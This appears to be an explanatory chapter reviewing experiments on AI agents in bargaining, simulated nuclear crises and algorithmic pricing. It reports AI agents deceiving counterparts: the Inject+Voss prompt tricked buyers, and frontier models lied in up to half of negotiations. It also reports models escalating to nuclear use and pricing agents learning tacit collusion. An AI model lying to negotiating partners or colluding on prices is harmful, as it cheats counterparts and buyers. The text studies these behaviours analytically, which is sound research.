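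## Hard and soft bargaining between agents

In the server experiment, Mythos 5 agents usually ended their conflict by agreement. An agent that buys, sells or rents for its owner gains nothing without an agreement, so its main threat is to walk away. Pressing for better terms at the risk of losing the deal is a mild form of brinkmanship. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle deals with suppliers.

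### What bargainers divide

Suppose an agent is selling a used chair that a furniture store would buy for $40, and the buyer's agent could get a similar chair from a store for $120. These alternatives set each side's walk-away value, the price at which it does equally well with or without a deal. Negotiation researchers call each side's alternative its BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Any price between $40 and $120 leaves both sides better off than walking away. At a price of P, the seller gains P − 40 and the buyer gains 120 − P, so the gains always total $80.

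An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal. It is the right result when the seller's walk-away value is above the buyer's, because no price would suit both. In the chair example, an impasse loses the agents $80 they could have shared. They may not realise this, since each usually knows only its own walk-away value. An agent that refuses an offer may have a better alternative, or it may be holding out for a bigger share.

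If price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss. With several issues, the two sides can also increase the total value. Suppose a landlord values a long lease at 8 points and a late move-in date at 2, while the tenant values an early date at 8 and a short lease at 2. Splitting the difference on both issues gives each side 5 points. If the landlord gets the long lease and the tenant gets the early date, each gets 8. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls increasing the total "value creation" and dividing it "value claiming".

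Hard bargaining here means demanding a large share and conceding slowly. An agent can bargain hard without being rude, for example by making an extreme demand in very friendly language.

### The MIT competition

The chair comes from a competition that researchers at MIT held in February 2025. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) analysed 180,098 negotiations between agents in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, and 278 people wrote the agents' prompts. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. Entrants then learned how their agents had done and could revise their prompts. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over the chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Each agent met every other agent twice per scenario, once in each role, which made 38,612 negotiations for each scenario. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

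Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pushing for one's own interests. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of ratings agreed well (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows four agents and one chair negotiation for each.

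| Agent | Warmth | Dominance | Result as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | Opened at $100, sold at $80 |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | Opened at $150, sold at $126 with a free cushion |
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | Refused to go below $140, buyer left |
| Loser | 0 | 0 | Held out for $200, buyer left |

The buyer that met Therapist 2.0 paid $6 more than the store's price, so it would have done better to walk away unless it valued the cushion.

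Agents reached a deal in 68% of chair negotiations, 69% of job negotiations and 63% of rental negotiations. Warm agents closed more deals in all three. In chair negotiations, an agent with a 60% chance of a deal would have had about a 71% chance if its prompt had scored 50 points higher for warmth. The published estimate is rounded, so the 71% could be off by about 5 points in either direction.

When agents reached a deal, dominant agents got more from it. A dominance score 50 points higher was associated with about $4 more on the chair and 28 more points on the job contract, but made no clear difference on the rental contract. In the two contract scenarios, warm agents got slightly worse terms when they made a deal. They still earned more overall because they reached an impasse less often, and an impasse left each side with only 500 points. In job negotiations, a deal was worth about 4,290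 points to the two sides together, almost regardless of how warm or dominant they were, compared with 1,000 for an impasse.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' three final scenarios, an agent's dominance had no statistically significant relationship with how often it reached a deal. This gives little support to their conclusion that dominant agents lost part of their advantage through impasses. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended in impasse, but the clear difference in deal rates was between warm and cold agents. MIT Sloan illustrates the drawback of ruthlessness with an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose counterparts often walked away. That agent had the lowest possible score for warmth and the highest for dominance, so the example does not show which trait drove them away.

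Some of the best results had little to do with either trait. An agent called Inject+Voss asked its counterparts to list their first, second and final offers, and falsely told them that it would not see the answers. One buyer listed $100, $110 and $120. The agent accepted $120, taking the whole $80 gain. It came second for value claimed, but its counterparts rated it in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. The overall winner, NegoMate, wrote out a detailed analysis before bargaining. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations and left the second-best impression.

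### When toughness pays

An agent's average gain is the chance of a deal times the agent's share times the total at stake. The next table applies this to the $80 chair, with made-up figures for a soft agent and a hard one.

| | Chance of a deal | Agent's share | Agent's average gain | Counterpart's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 80% | 45% | $28.80 | $35.20 | $64 |
| Hard | 60% | 65% | $31.20 | $16.80 | $48 |

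Hard bargaining earns the hard agent an extra $2.40 and costs its counterpart $18.40. The hard agent would earn more than the soft one as long as it closed more than 55% of its negotiations (0.80 × 0.45 ÷ 0.65). Each lost deal wastes $80, so any fall in the deal rate lowers the two sides' combined gain. Between deal rates of 55% and 80%, hard bargaining therefore benefits the agent's owner but reduces the combined gain.

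Whether hard bargaining would spread depends on which agents meet each other. Suppose two soft agents reach a deal 90% of the time and split the gain equally. A soft and a hard agent reach a deal 75% of the time, and the hard one takes 70% of the gain. Two hard agents also split the gain equally, but reach a deal only with probability h. The table gives the average gain of the agent named on the left.

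| | Against a soft agent | Against a hard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | $36 | $18 |
| Hard | $42 | $40 × h |

A hard agent earns more than a soft one against soft opponents, so hard agents spread while they are rare. If h is 60%, a hard agent also earns more than a soft one against hard opponents ($24 compared with $18). The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and all agents end up hard, earning $24 each instead of the $36 they would earn if all were soft. If h is 30%, a hard agent earns only $12 against another hard agent, and the game has the structure of hawk-dove. The population settles at half hard and half soft, with an average gain of $27. A higher deal rate between hard agents can therefore leave everyone worse off, as less damaging fights can in hawk-dove.

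Soft agents could stop hard ones from spreading by turning down deals with them more often. If fewer than 64% of negotiations between the two types ended in a deal, a hard agent would average less from them than the $36 that soft agents earn from each other. But each deal that a soft agent turns down costs it $24, so an agent that considers only the current deal will accept it.

The MIT estimates suggest that dominance and coldness have different effects. For the chair, counting impasses as zero, a dominance score 50 points higher went with about $3.00 more for the agent and $2.50 less for its counterpart. This is close to a pure transfer, with no clear loss in the total. A warmth score 50 points lower went with about $3.00 less for the agent and $4.50 less for its counterpart. Owners would have a reason to make their agents dominant but not to make them cold. However, the estimates add the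 effects of each side's traits together, so they can't show whether two dominant agents deadlock unusually often. The spread of hard bargaining depends on that figure, h.

Owners may also choose hard agents even when hard agents don't earn more. In the preliminary round, warm agents earned more and dominance made no clear difference. But the 157 entrants who submitted agents to both rounds made their prompts colder and more dominant on average for the final.

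Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth and dominance at random in their competition, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The two traits together explained about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned. The prizes also rewarded speed and making a good impression as well as earnings, which may have shaped entrants' prompts. All the agents ran on a single small model, and newer models may react differently to a cold message.

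All the negotiations were also one-off. Repeated dealings could favour warmth, because counterparts could refuse to deal again with an agent that had treated them badly. But repetition could also favour toughness, since a record of walking away could make an agent's threats more believable.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay however badly the other behaves. Scarcity can leave an agent with such poor alternatives.

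### Personalities assigned by researchers

Researchers can avoid the problem of who wrote the prompts by assigning personalities themselves. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) did this in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* with pairs of agents that haggled over consumer products. Disagreeable agents received a prompt that described them as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish and cold, among other things, and agreeable agents received the opposite adjectives. The table shows how often the pairs reached a deal in about 100 negotiations per condition.

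| Model | No personality | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% or 40% | 60% | 0% |

(The paper gives two different figures for Claude without a personality.)

Keluskar and colleagues examined agents' offers to test whether those described as very uncooperative were simply following instructions when they refused deals. Disagreeable agents moved away from their opening offers and made counteroffers about as often as other agents, but they almost never accepted an offer. Agents told outright never to accept behaved differently, so plain refusal does not fully explain the collapse. The researchers also found that harsh adjectives exaggerated the effect, and that the effect remaining under neutral wording varied between models. Few owners would describe their agent as very unkind, so the collapse to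 1% probably overstates the effect of an ordinary instruction to bargain hard.

In most of the study's groups, every agent had the same personality. The study therefore shows what happens when hard agents bargain with each other, which the MIT estimates don't settle, but it doesn't show how much a hard agent gains from bargaining with a soft one. If two hard agents almost never reached a deal and the other figures in the two-by-two table stayed the same, the share of hard agents would level off at a quarter of the population.

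Models without any personality prompt also differ widely. These pairs reached deals less often than the agents in the MIT competition, even though most of the pairs ran larger models. Deal rates from different experiments are hard to compare because they depend on the products, the walk-away values and the number of rounds allowed.

### Newer models

Early work focused on the tone of the messages. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi, Chia and colleagues introduced NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games, and found that models could change their payoffs by pretending to be desperate or insulting the other side. Those models are now obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

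*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, December 2025) tested six later models on the same games. In one game, a seller whose item had cost 40 units faced a buyer who would pay up to 60. Each model played 120 games in each role. Their results differed widely, which suggests that the models had not all worked out the same best strategy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. A model can therefore be hard in one role and soft in the other, so it is risky to describe it as simply "aggressive".

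Ríos and colleagues also found that opening offers strongly predicted final prices when a model played against itself, with a correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They interpret this as anchoring, a bias towards the first number mentioned. If they are right, owners have a reason to have their agents open with extreme demands.

However, part of the correlation may come from the method. The researchers expressed the opening and final prices as fractions of the range between the two walk-away values, and this range changed from game to game. If every seller opened at 50 and every game ended at 48, neither price would vary, but the two fractions would still rise and fall together as the walk-away values changed. Sellers did often open at 50, whatever the item had cost them. A better test would set the opening offer at random and check whether the final price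 changed with it.

How hard an agent bargains is easier to measure from its offers than from its tone. If two sellers both come down from $120 to $90, but one moves in small steps while the other waits until the last round, the one who waits runs a greater risk of ending without a deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues) proposes two measures based on offers, one for the timing of concessions and one for how rigid the offers are, and uses them to compare people with four language models.

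The PieArena tests suggest that more recent models seldom deadlock. Zhu and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on cases from a business-school negotiation course. When different models bargained with each other for up to six rounds, the deal rate ranged from 78.9% for ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. These rates somewhat overstate how often language models reach deals, because the researchers first screened out models that failed to complete a trial negotiation. Almost all the models also stayed within their walk-away values.

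Agents reached fewer impasses but did not always find the best deals. In a job negotiation with several issues, pairs of business students achieved 87% of the highest possible joint gain on average. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved only 80%. Adding software that prompted the models to work out the other side's preferences and plan each round raised Claude Opus 4.5's result to 90% but barely changed GPT-5's. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from missed trades rather than tough bargaining, and better preparation can reduce it.

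Deception was common. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 about 34% and Grok 4 about 11%. Lie rates were often higher when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 50% in a price negotiation and 23% in negotiations over several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check when there is nothing else to discuss. Falsely claiming to have another buyer is an easy way to threaten to walk away.

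Agents that lied more than their counterparts took only slightly more of the gain. The largest possible difference in lie rates was associated with a share about 3 percentage points larger than when there was no difference. Agents with better reputation scores took smaller shares, but this doesn't prove that a good reputation is a handicap, because agents may be better liked for giving more away.

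### When a strong model meets a weak one

An agent may bargain softly and lose because its model is weak, even if its owner never asked it to be generous. In another NegotiationArena game, one side proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 83.35 units on average when it made proposals to GPT-4.1 mini. Ríos and colleagues think such results suggest that stronger models could systematically exploit weaker ones.

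Trained people can lose to a model as well. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 negotiate the price of a property with business students at the end of their negotiation course, and GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain. GPT-5 was always the buyer, though, so that role may explain some of its lead. In a job negotiation with seven issues, both sides played both roles. The students, who had just been coached for that kind of negotiation, took 53.8%, which was not significantly different from an equal split.

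The best evidence from real owners comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a trial run in December 2025 and published in April 2026. Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to trade, their asking prices and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the owners met to hand over the goods. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them, while in the other two each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Participants did not know about this comparison at first.

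VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and that the 186 deals were worth just over $4,000. In the mixed markets, Opus agents closed about two more deals each than Haiku agents. On average, they also sold items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $22.

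The models were assigned at random, so these differences are better evidence of cause than the MIT comparison of warm and cold prompts. Opus agents got better prices and also closed more deals, whereas hard bargaining usually gets better terms at the risk of losing the deal. But the trial was small and involved colleagues trading inexpensive goods that few of them urgently needed, so it is weak evidence of how the same models would bargain over something scarce.

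Participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage. Owners can tell that something went wrong when their agent fails to reach a deal, but a sale at $19 instead of $22 looks like a success, so owners who judge their agents only by whether they close deals would miss the loss.

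## Brinkmanship in simulated crises

The most direct tests of brinkmanship put language models in simulated military crises, where pressing too hard can start a nuclear war. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes two such studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the scenario's framing strongly affected the models' choices. The models in both studies are now obsolete. Payne adds that such studies mostly used single decisions or simple payoffs, which leave little room for reputation or learning.

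### Payne's crisis tournament

Payne ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The players led two fictional nuclear powers, one with better technology and more warheads and the other with a much larger army.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words, which ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Each option had a number that the models did not see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side with the higher number generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a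 lead of 5 points won the game outright.

Any action that involved nuclear weapons, even as a warning, had a 5–15% chance of being raised one to three steps by accident. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. After one of them, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its rival would think it more reckless than it was, and planned to use this reputation to secure its gains.

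These accidents resemble Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance," but they are milder because they only made one side's move harsher and did not ruin both sides. Under the rules, both sides would be destroyed only if they both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, and every game produced a winner.

### Why no model backed down

Eight of the 30 options involved a concession, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of actions. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

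The scoring offers a simpler explanation. A side that chose a milder action than its rival lost ground, and no settlement could be better for both sides than fighting on. The scenarios also discouraged yielding. In one, backing down would make allies defect, and in another, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A player that wants to win such a game has little reason to make concessions, whatever its training. In Anthropic's server experiment, agents could agree to stop, and many did.

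The roles may have added to the aggression. Payne modelled the two powers on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 and described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Gemini 3 Flash, playing that leader, called its "intuitive with bravado" style a deliberate tool, but the phrase came from its briefing. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show how much of the aggression common to all three models came from the roles. Showing that would require games between leaders without such personalities.

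Payne also concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. The other 73% includes both rivals that escalated and rivals that stayed at the same level. A threat meant to stop a rival from escalating has worked if the rival stays at the same level, but here it is counted as a failure. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to back them up, so the figure mostly describes one model's weak threats. Comparing the 27% with how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened would show whether threats had any effect.

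Payne reports tactical nuclear strikes in 95% of games, but that figure counts every option at or above "limited nuclear use", including two that only threaten an attack on cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to that level.

### What a deadline changes

Twelve of the games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The other nine had only a general limit of 40 turns. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model. The last two columns give the average action on Payne's hidden scale.

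| Model | Won, no deadline | Won, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

With a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 75%. The last two columns show that only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as aggressive as before and lost mainly because GPT-5.2 had become more aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one.

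A deadline can make the losing side more willing to risk disaster. Suppose that winning is worth 20, losing is worth 0 and disaster is worth −80. If the losing side still has an even chance of winning without escalating, holding back has an expected value of 10. By the critical-risk formula, it should accept at most a 10% chance of disaster to win. On the last turn it can no longer recover, so the value of holding back falls to 0 and the acceptable risk doubles to 20%. GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly on the last turn of a game it was losing, noting that "there is no future turn to recover".

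Players also have no retaliation to fear on the last turn, since the game ends before the rival can respond. Their earlier restraint is then a poor guide to what they will do. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude Sonnet 4 was ahead by almost 4 points and took GPT-5.2's failure to act on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline.

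Twenty-one games are too few to establish the size of the effect, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power, while in some of those with deadlines the models faced the imminent destruction of their country or government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a cleaner test.

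In a simpler test, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) scripted nine rounds of a crisis and had nine models choose the tenth move. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, a launch guaranteed victory, and Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win. With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it was losing and never when it was level or ahead, which is consistent with desperation. But GPT-5.2 launched in every run, even when it was far ahead, so desperation cannot be the whole explanation.

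The rival could not hit back, so this was not brinkmanship. Touchent did not test earlier rounds for comparison, and the results depended heavily on wording. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was ahead, it launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in Japanese.

Some models often cooperate even in a known last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) analysed ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Cooperation also changed greatly between generations. It fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested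 and may respond to deadlines quite differently.

### Attack or wait

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, reduced a crisis to a repeated game in which every agent either attacked or did nothing each round. The first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking alone was best, followed by peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

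This ranking makes the game a prisoner's dilemma rather than chicken, because yielding to an attacker is worse than a collision, which is the worst outcome in chicken. An agent that expects an attack should therefore attack too, so the experiment tests first strikes rather than brinkmanship.

Chupilkin ran 20 games per model in each of four versions. In the basic version, two agents played without knowing how many rounds there would be. The other three each made one change, either adding a third agent, announcing that there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting agents send public messages. The table shows how many games ended in an attack. Some of the figures for single models are calculated from the changes that Chupilkin reports.

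| Model | Basic | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Every game lasted at most ten rounds, whether or not the agents were told, so announcing the limit changed only what they knew. When told, even the Claude Sonnet agents, which had never attacked in the basic version, attacked in every game. An attack in round one ended 60 of the 80 games. If both agents expect an attack in round ten, they have no future peace to protect in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. In Payne's tournament, an early attack usually did not end the game and the rival could hit back, so a cautious player had more reason to wait.

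With a third agent, the share of individual agents that attacked rose from 49% to 62%, so the larger group seems to have made each agent more willing to attack. The share of games with an attack also rose, but that would have happened even if no agent had become more aggressive, because more agents could attack. Chupilkin found that agents in the larger group more often cited the danger of being attacked first.

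When agents could message each other, the share that attacked fell from 49% to 26%. Chupilkin attributes the drop to messages helping agents build trust, but the timing makes this unlikely to be the main reason. Agents could read each other's messages only from the next round, and 33 of the 34 games with an attack ended in round one. The number of games ending in round one was 51 without messaging and 33 with it, so attacks had become less common before any agent had read a message. Knowing that they would be able to talk may have made agents more patient, or the mention of communication in the prompt may have suggested cooperation. The experiment provides little evidence on whether a reassuring message can stop an agent that is about to attack.

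### Chicken and the choice of opponent

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, tested ten open-weight models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters on the game of chicken. Each pair of models played 300 single-round games without communicating. Granite 4.1 8B refused to swerve in 96% of rounds, but the 3B and 30B versions always swerved. Neither a model's size nor its maker therefore reliably predicts how it will play.

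Taking more risks did not lead to higher scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two Granite models that always swerved had the highest scores, about 87, while the 8B version scored 70. Compared with the hawk-dove equilibrium, this group of models took too many risks even from a selfish point of view. They could not learn from this because every game was a single round.

The experiment does not show whether a model dares more against some opponents than others, because each model chose without any record of its opponent's play. The pairing could affect how often both models dared, but it gave neither a reason to change its own choice. Affonso included chicken among 38 games and reports low risk-taking for 20 of 25 models. This is weak evidence that most models swerve, because the risk-taking measure seems to combine chicken with games about signalling and cheap talk.

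Chupilkin's games apparently used copies of one model throughout, so the main evidence on games between different models comes from Payne's tournament. In the scenario about alliances, a game between Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash escalated to a threat to destroy cities. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. GPT-5.2 went further against Claude Sonnet 4, in a game that escalated to a nuclear strike on a military base. This suggests that the opponent affects how far a model escalates, but each comparison rests on a single game.

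Payne argues from games between copies of the same model that conflict can speed up when both sides believe each other's threats. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which rated each other as highly credible, finished their game in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible and kept the peace for 40 turns. The two games also used different scenarios. Both results fit the simpler explanation that credibility makes a rival easier to predict, and that the effect depends on what each side expects its rival to do.

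### Commercial deadlines

The incentive to gamble can arise even without nuclear weapons, whenever an agent that is behind at the deadline gets nothing and its rival will have no chance to respond. Payne's closest scenario to a commercial contest was a race for mining permits that expired on turn 15, when the side holding more territory would win all of them. GPT-5.2 won both of its games in this scenario by using nuclear weapons. An agent competing for the last place in an auction or a booking system may face a similar choice between certain failure and a risky last-minute move.

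Most commercial deadlines are less extreme than the tournament's. A buyer whose agent fails to close a deal by Friday can often extend the deadline or go to another seller, so the agent still has a reason to hold back. The two sides can also split the difference, which Payne's players could not do. Both have a reason to make concessions as time runs out, because they would lose the deal in an impasse. The absence of concessions in the tournament is therefore poor evidence that purchasing agents will refuse to compromise. Commercial agents also usually have fewer ways to harm a rival, and their owners may have to deal with the same firm again.

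Owners can still make a deadline more dangerous by telling an agent to win the contract whatever it takes when losing it would only mildly disappoint them. The agent's restraint in negotiations without time pressure would not reveal the problem, and could mislead owners just as GPT-5.2's earlier caution misled its rivals. To test for this, an owner could give the agent the same task against the same rival several times, changing only the time left and what the instructions say about failure.

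## Pricing agents and the threat of a price war

In a price war, sellers who compete for the same customers keep undercutting each other until none of them earns much. Sellers usually compete repeatedly with no known last round, so the threat of a future price war can keep prices high. Buyers then pay more than they would in a price war.

A price cut is aggressive, in the sense used here, if the seller loses money by it and makes it only to hurt a rival, for example as a punishment. An ordinary price cut isn't aggressive, because the seller wants the extra customers and would gain just as much if its rivals found other customers.

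### Why peace can pay

Most of the experiments use a simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. Several sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same moment in each round. Buyers lean towards cheaper products but don't all choose the cheapest, and some buy nothing. Seller i's sales, as a share of all potential buyers, are

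qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)],

and its profit is

πᵢ = (pᵢ − c)qᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the seller's price, c is the cost of one unit, a is the quality of the product and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the products are. When it is small, a slightly lower price attracts many more buyers. The usual values are c = 1, a = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25.

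*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives the results for four sellers. The competitive price is the equilibrium when each seller maximises its profit in a single round, and the monopoly price is what one owner of all four would charge.

| | Price | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| All four compete | 1.33 | 0.08 each |
| All four charge the monopoly price | 2.05 | 0.20 each |
| One undercuts, three stay at 2.05 | 1.50 for the undercutter | 0.34 for the undercutter, 0.08 for each rival |

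Since Calvano and colleagues, researchers have summarised such markets with a collusion index,

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π̄ is the sellers' average profit, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. It can mislead when prices rise too far. If all four sellers charged 3.00, most buyers would leave, each seller would earn about 0.03, and the index would be −0.40 even though buyers faced higher prices than under a monopoly.

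Suppose each seller follows the rule "charge 2.05 until somebody undercuts, then charge 1.33 for ever", and let γ again be the weight on the next round. Keeping to the high price is worth 0.20/(1 − γ). Undercutting brings 0.34 once and 0.08 in every later round, for a total of 0.34 + 0.08γ/(1 − γ). Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

γ ≥ (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54.

The most profitable undercut is to a price of about 1.60 rather than 1.50. It earns 0.355, which raises the required weight to about 0.56. With only two sellers, the required weight is about 0.39, because an undercutter has just one rival to take customers from.

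The punishment doesn't have to be permanent. One round of competition costs the undercutter 0.12, less than the 0.14 it gained, but two rounds are enough to deter it if γ is at least about 0.7. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the condition to sellers who detect an undercut only with probability ρ. With Lee's numbers, the required γ becomes 0.14/(0.14 + 0.12ρ), which is 0.70 if rivals notice half of all undercuts and 0.92 if they notice a tenth.

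Sellers that change their prices often are usually patient enough to sustain high prices. A firm that values next year's profit 10% less than this year's and reprices daily has a discount factor γ of about 0.9997 per round. But competing in every round is also an equilibrium, so the theory shows only that high prices are possible.

If the threat of a price war deters sellers from undercutting each other, no war occurs. The market then looks the same as one where sellers have never tried a lower price. Much of the research on pricing algorithms is about telling these two cases apart.

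### Learned punishment or too little exploration?

Calvano and colleagues gave the sellers an algorithm called Q-learning, which keeps the same kind of running estimate of future reward as the agents that learned to attack in Gathering. The situation is the set of prices from the last round, the action is a new price, and the reward is profit. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by picking one at random. It explores less often over time.

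These algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price, its rival cut too, and then both returned to their earlier prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, note that such punishments fade gradually over several rounds. The algorithms behaved much as deterrence theory requires, although nobody had programmed a threat.

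Other economists doubt that punishment keeps the prices high. According to Lee, Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) show that insufficient exploration can produce prices that merely look collusive. For example, an algorithm might try a price of 1.50 a few times while its rival happens to charge less, earn little, and stop trying that price. If the rival later settles at 1.90, the algorithm misses the many customers it could win by charging 1.50. More exploration would reveal the missed profit and bring prices down. Asker and colleagues, whom Lee also cites, found that the outcome depends on whether an algorithm learns what its other prices would have earned.

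Some algorithms cannot punish a particular rival, because they ignore what rivals charge. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested several in a market where every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, so the competitive price is close to cost. One of them, UCB, tracks its average profit at each price and gives a bonus to prices it has seldom tried. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum allowed. A likely reason is that the copies try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns what undercutting would earn.

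Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 finished near the competitive price after 10 million rounds. But pairs that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to reach that price. A shop that repriced every hour would take more than eleven years to complete 100,000 rounds.

Bichler and colleagues also cite a mathematical result showing that algorithms can keep prices high without threats. An algorithm has no "external regret" if, in the long run, no single fixed price would have earned it more. Two such algorithms can still settle into a pattern of high prices. They can't if both also have "no swap regret", a stricter condition under which neither would have gained by replacing every use of one price with another.

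The forced price cut is good evidence that Calvano's algorithms had learned to retaliate. But high prices can also arise without retaliation, as they did in the market with two copies of UCB, and regulators who looked only for threats would miss such markets.

### Language models that plan to avoid a war

Language models can set prices without a long training period. Fish and colleagues ran two-seller markets for 300 rounds with a 2023 version of GPT-4. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and could leave written plans for its next round. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and never mentioned collusion. One version of the prompt also included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

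Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts. They were higher under the prompt with the warning about profitability, where profits came close to the monopoly level.

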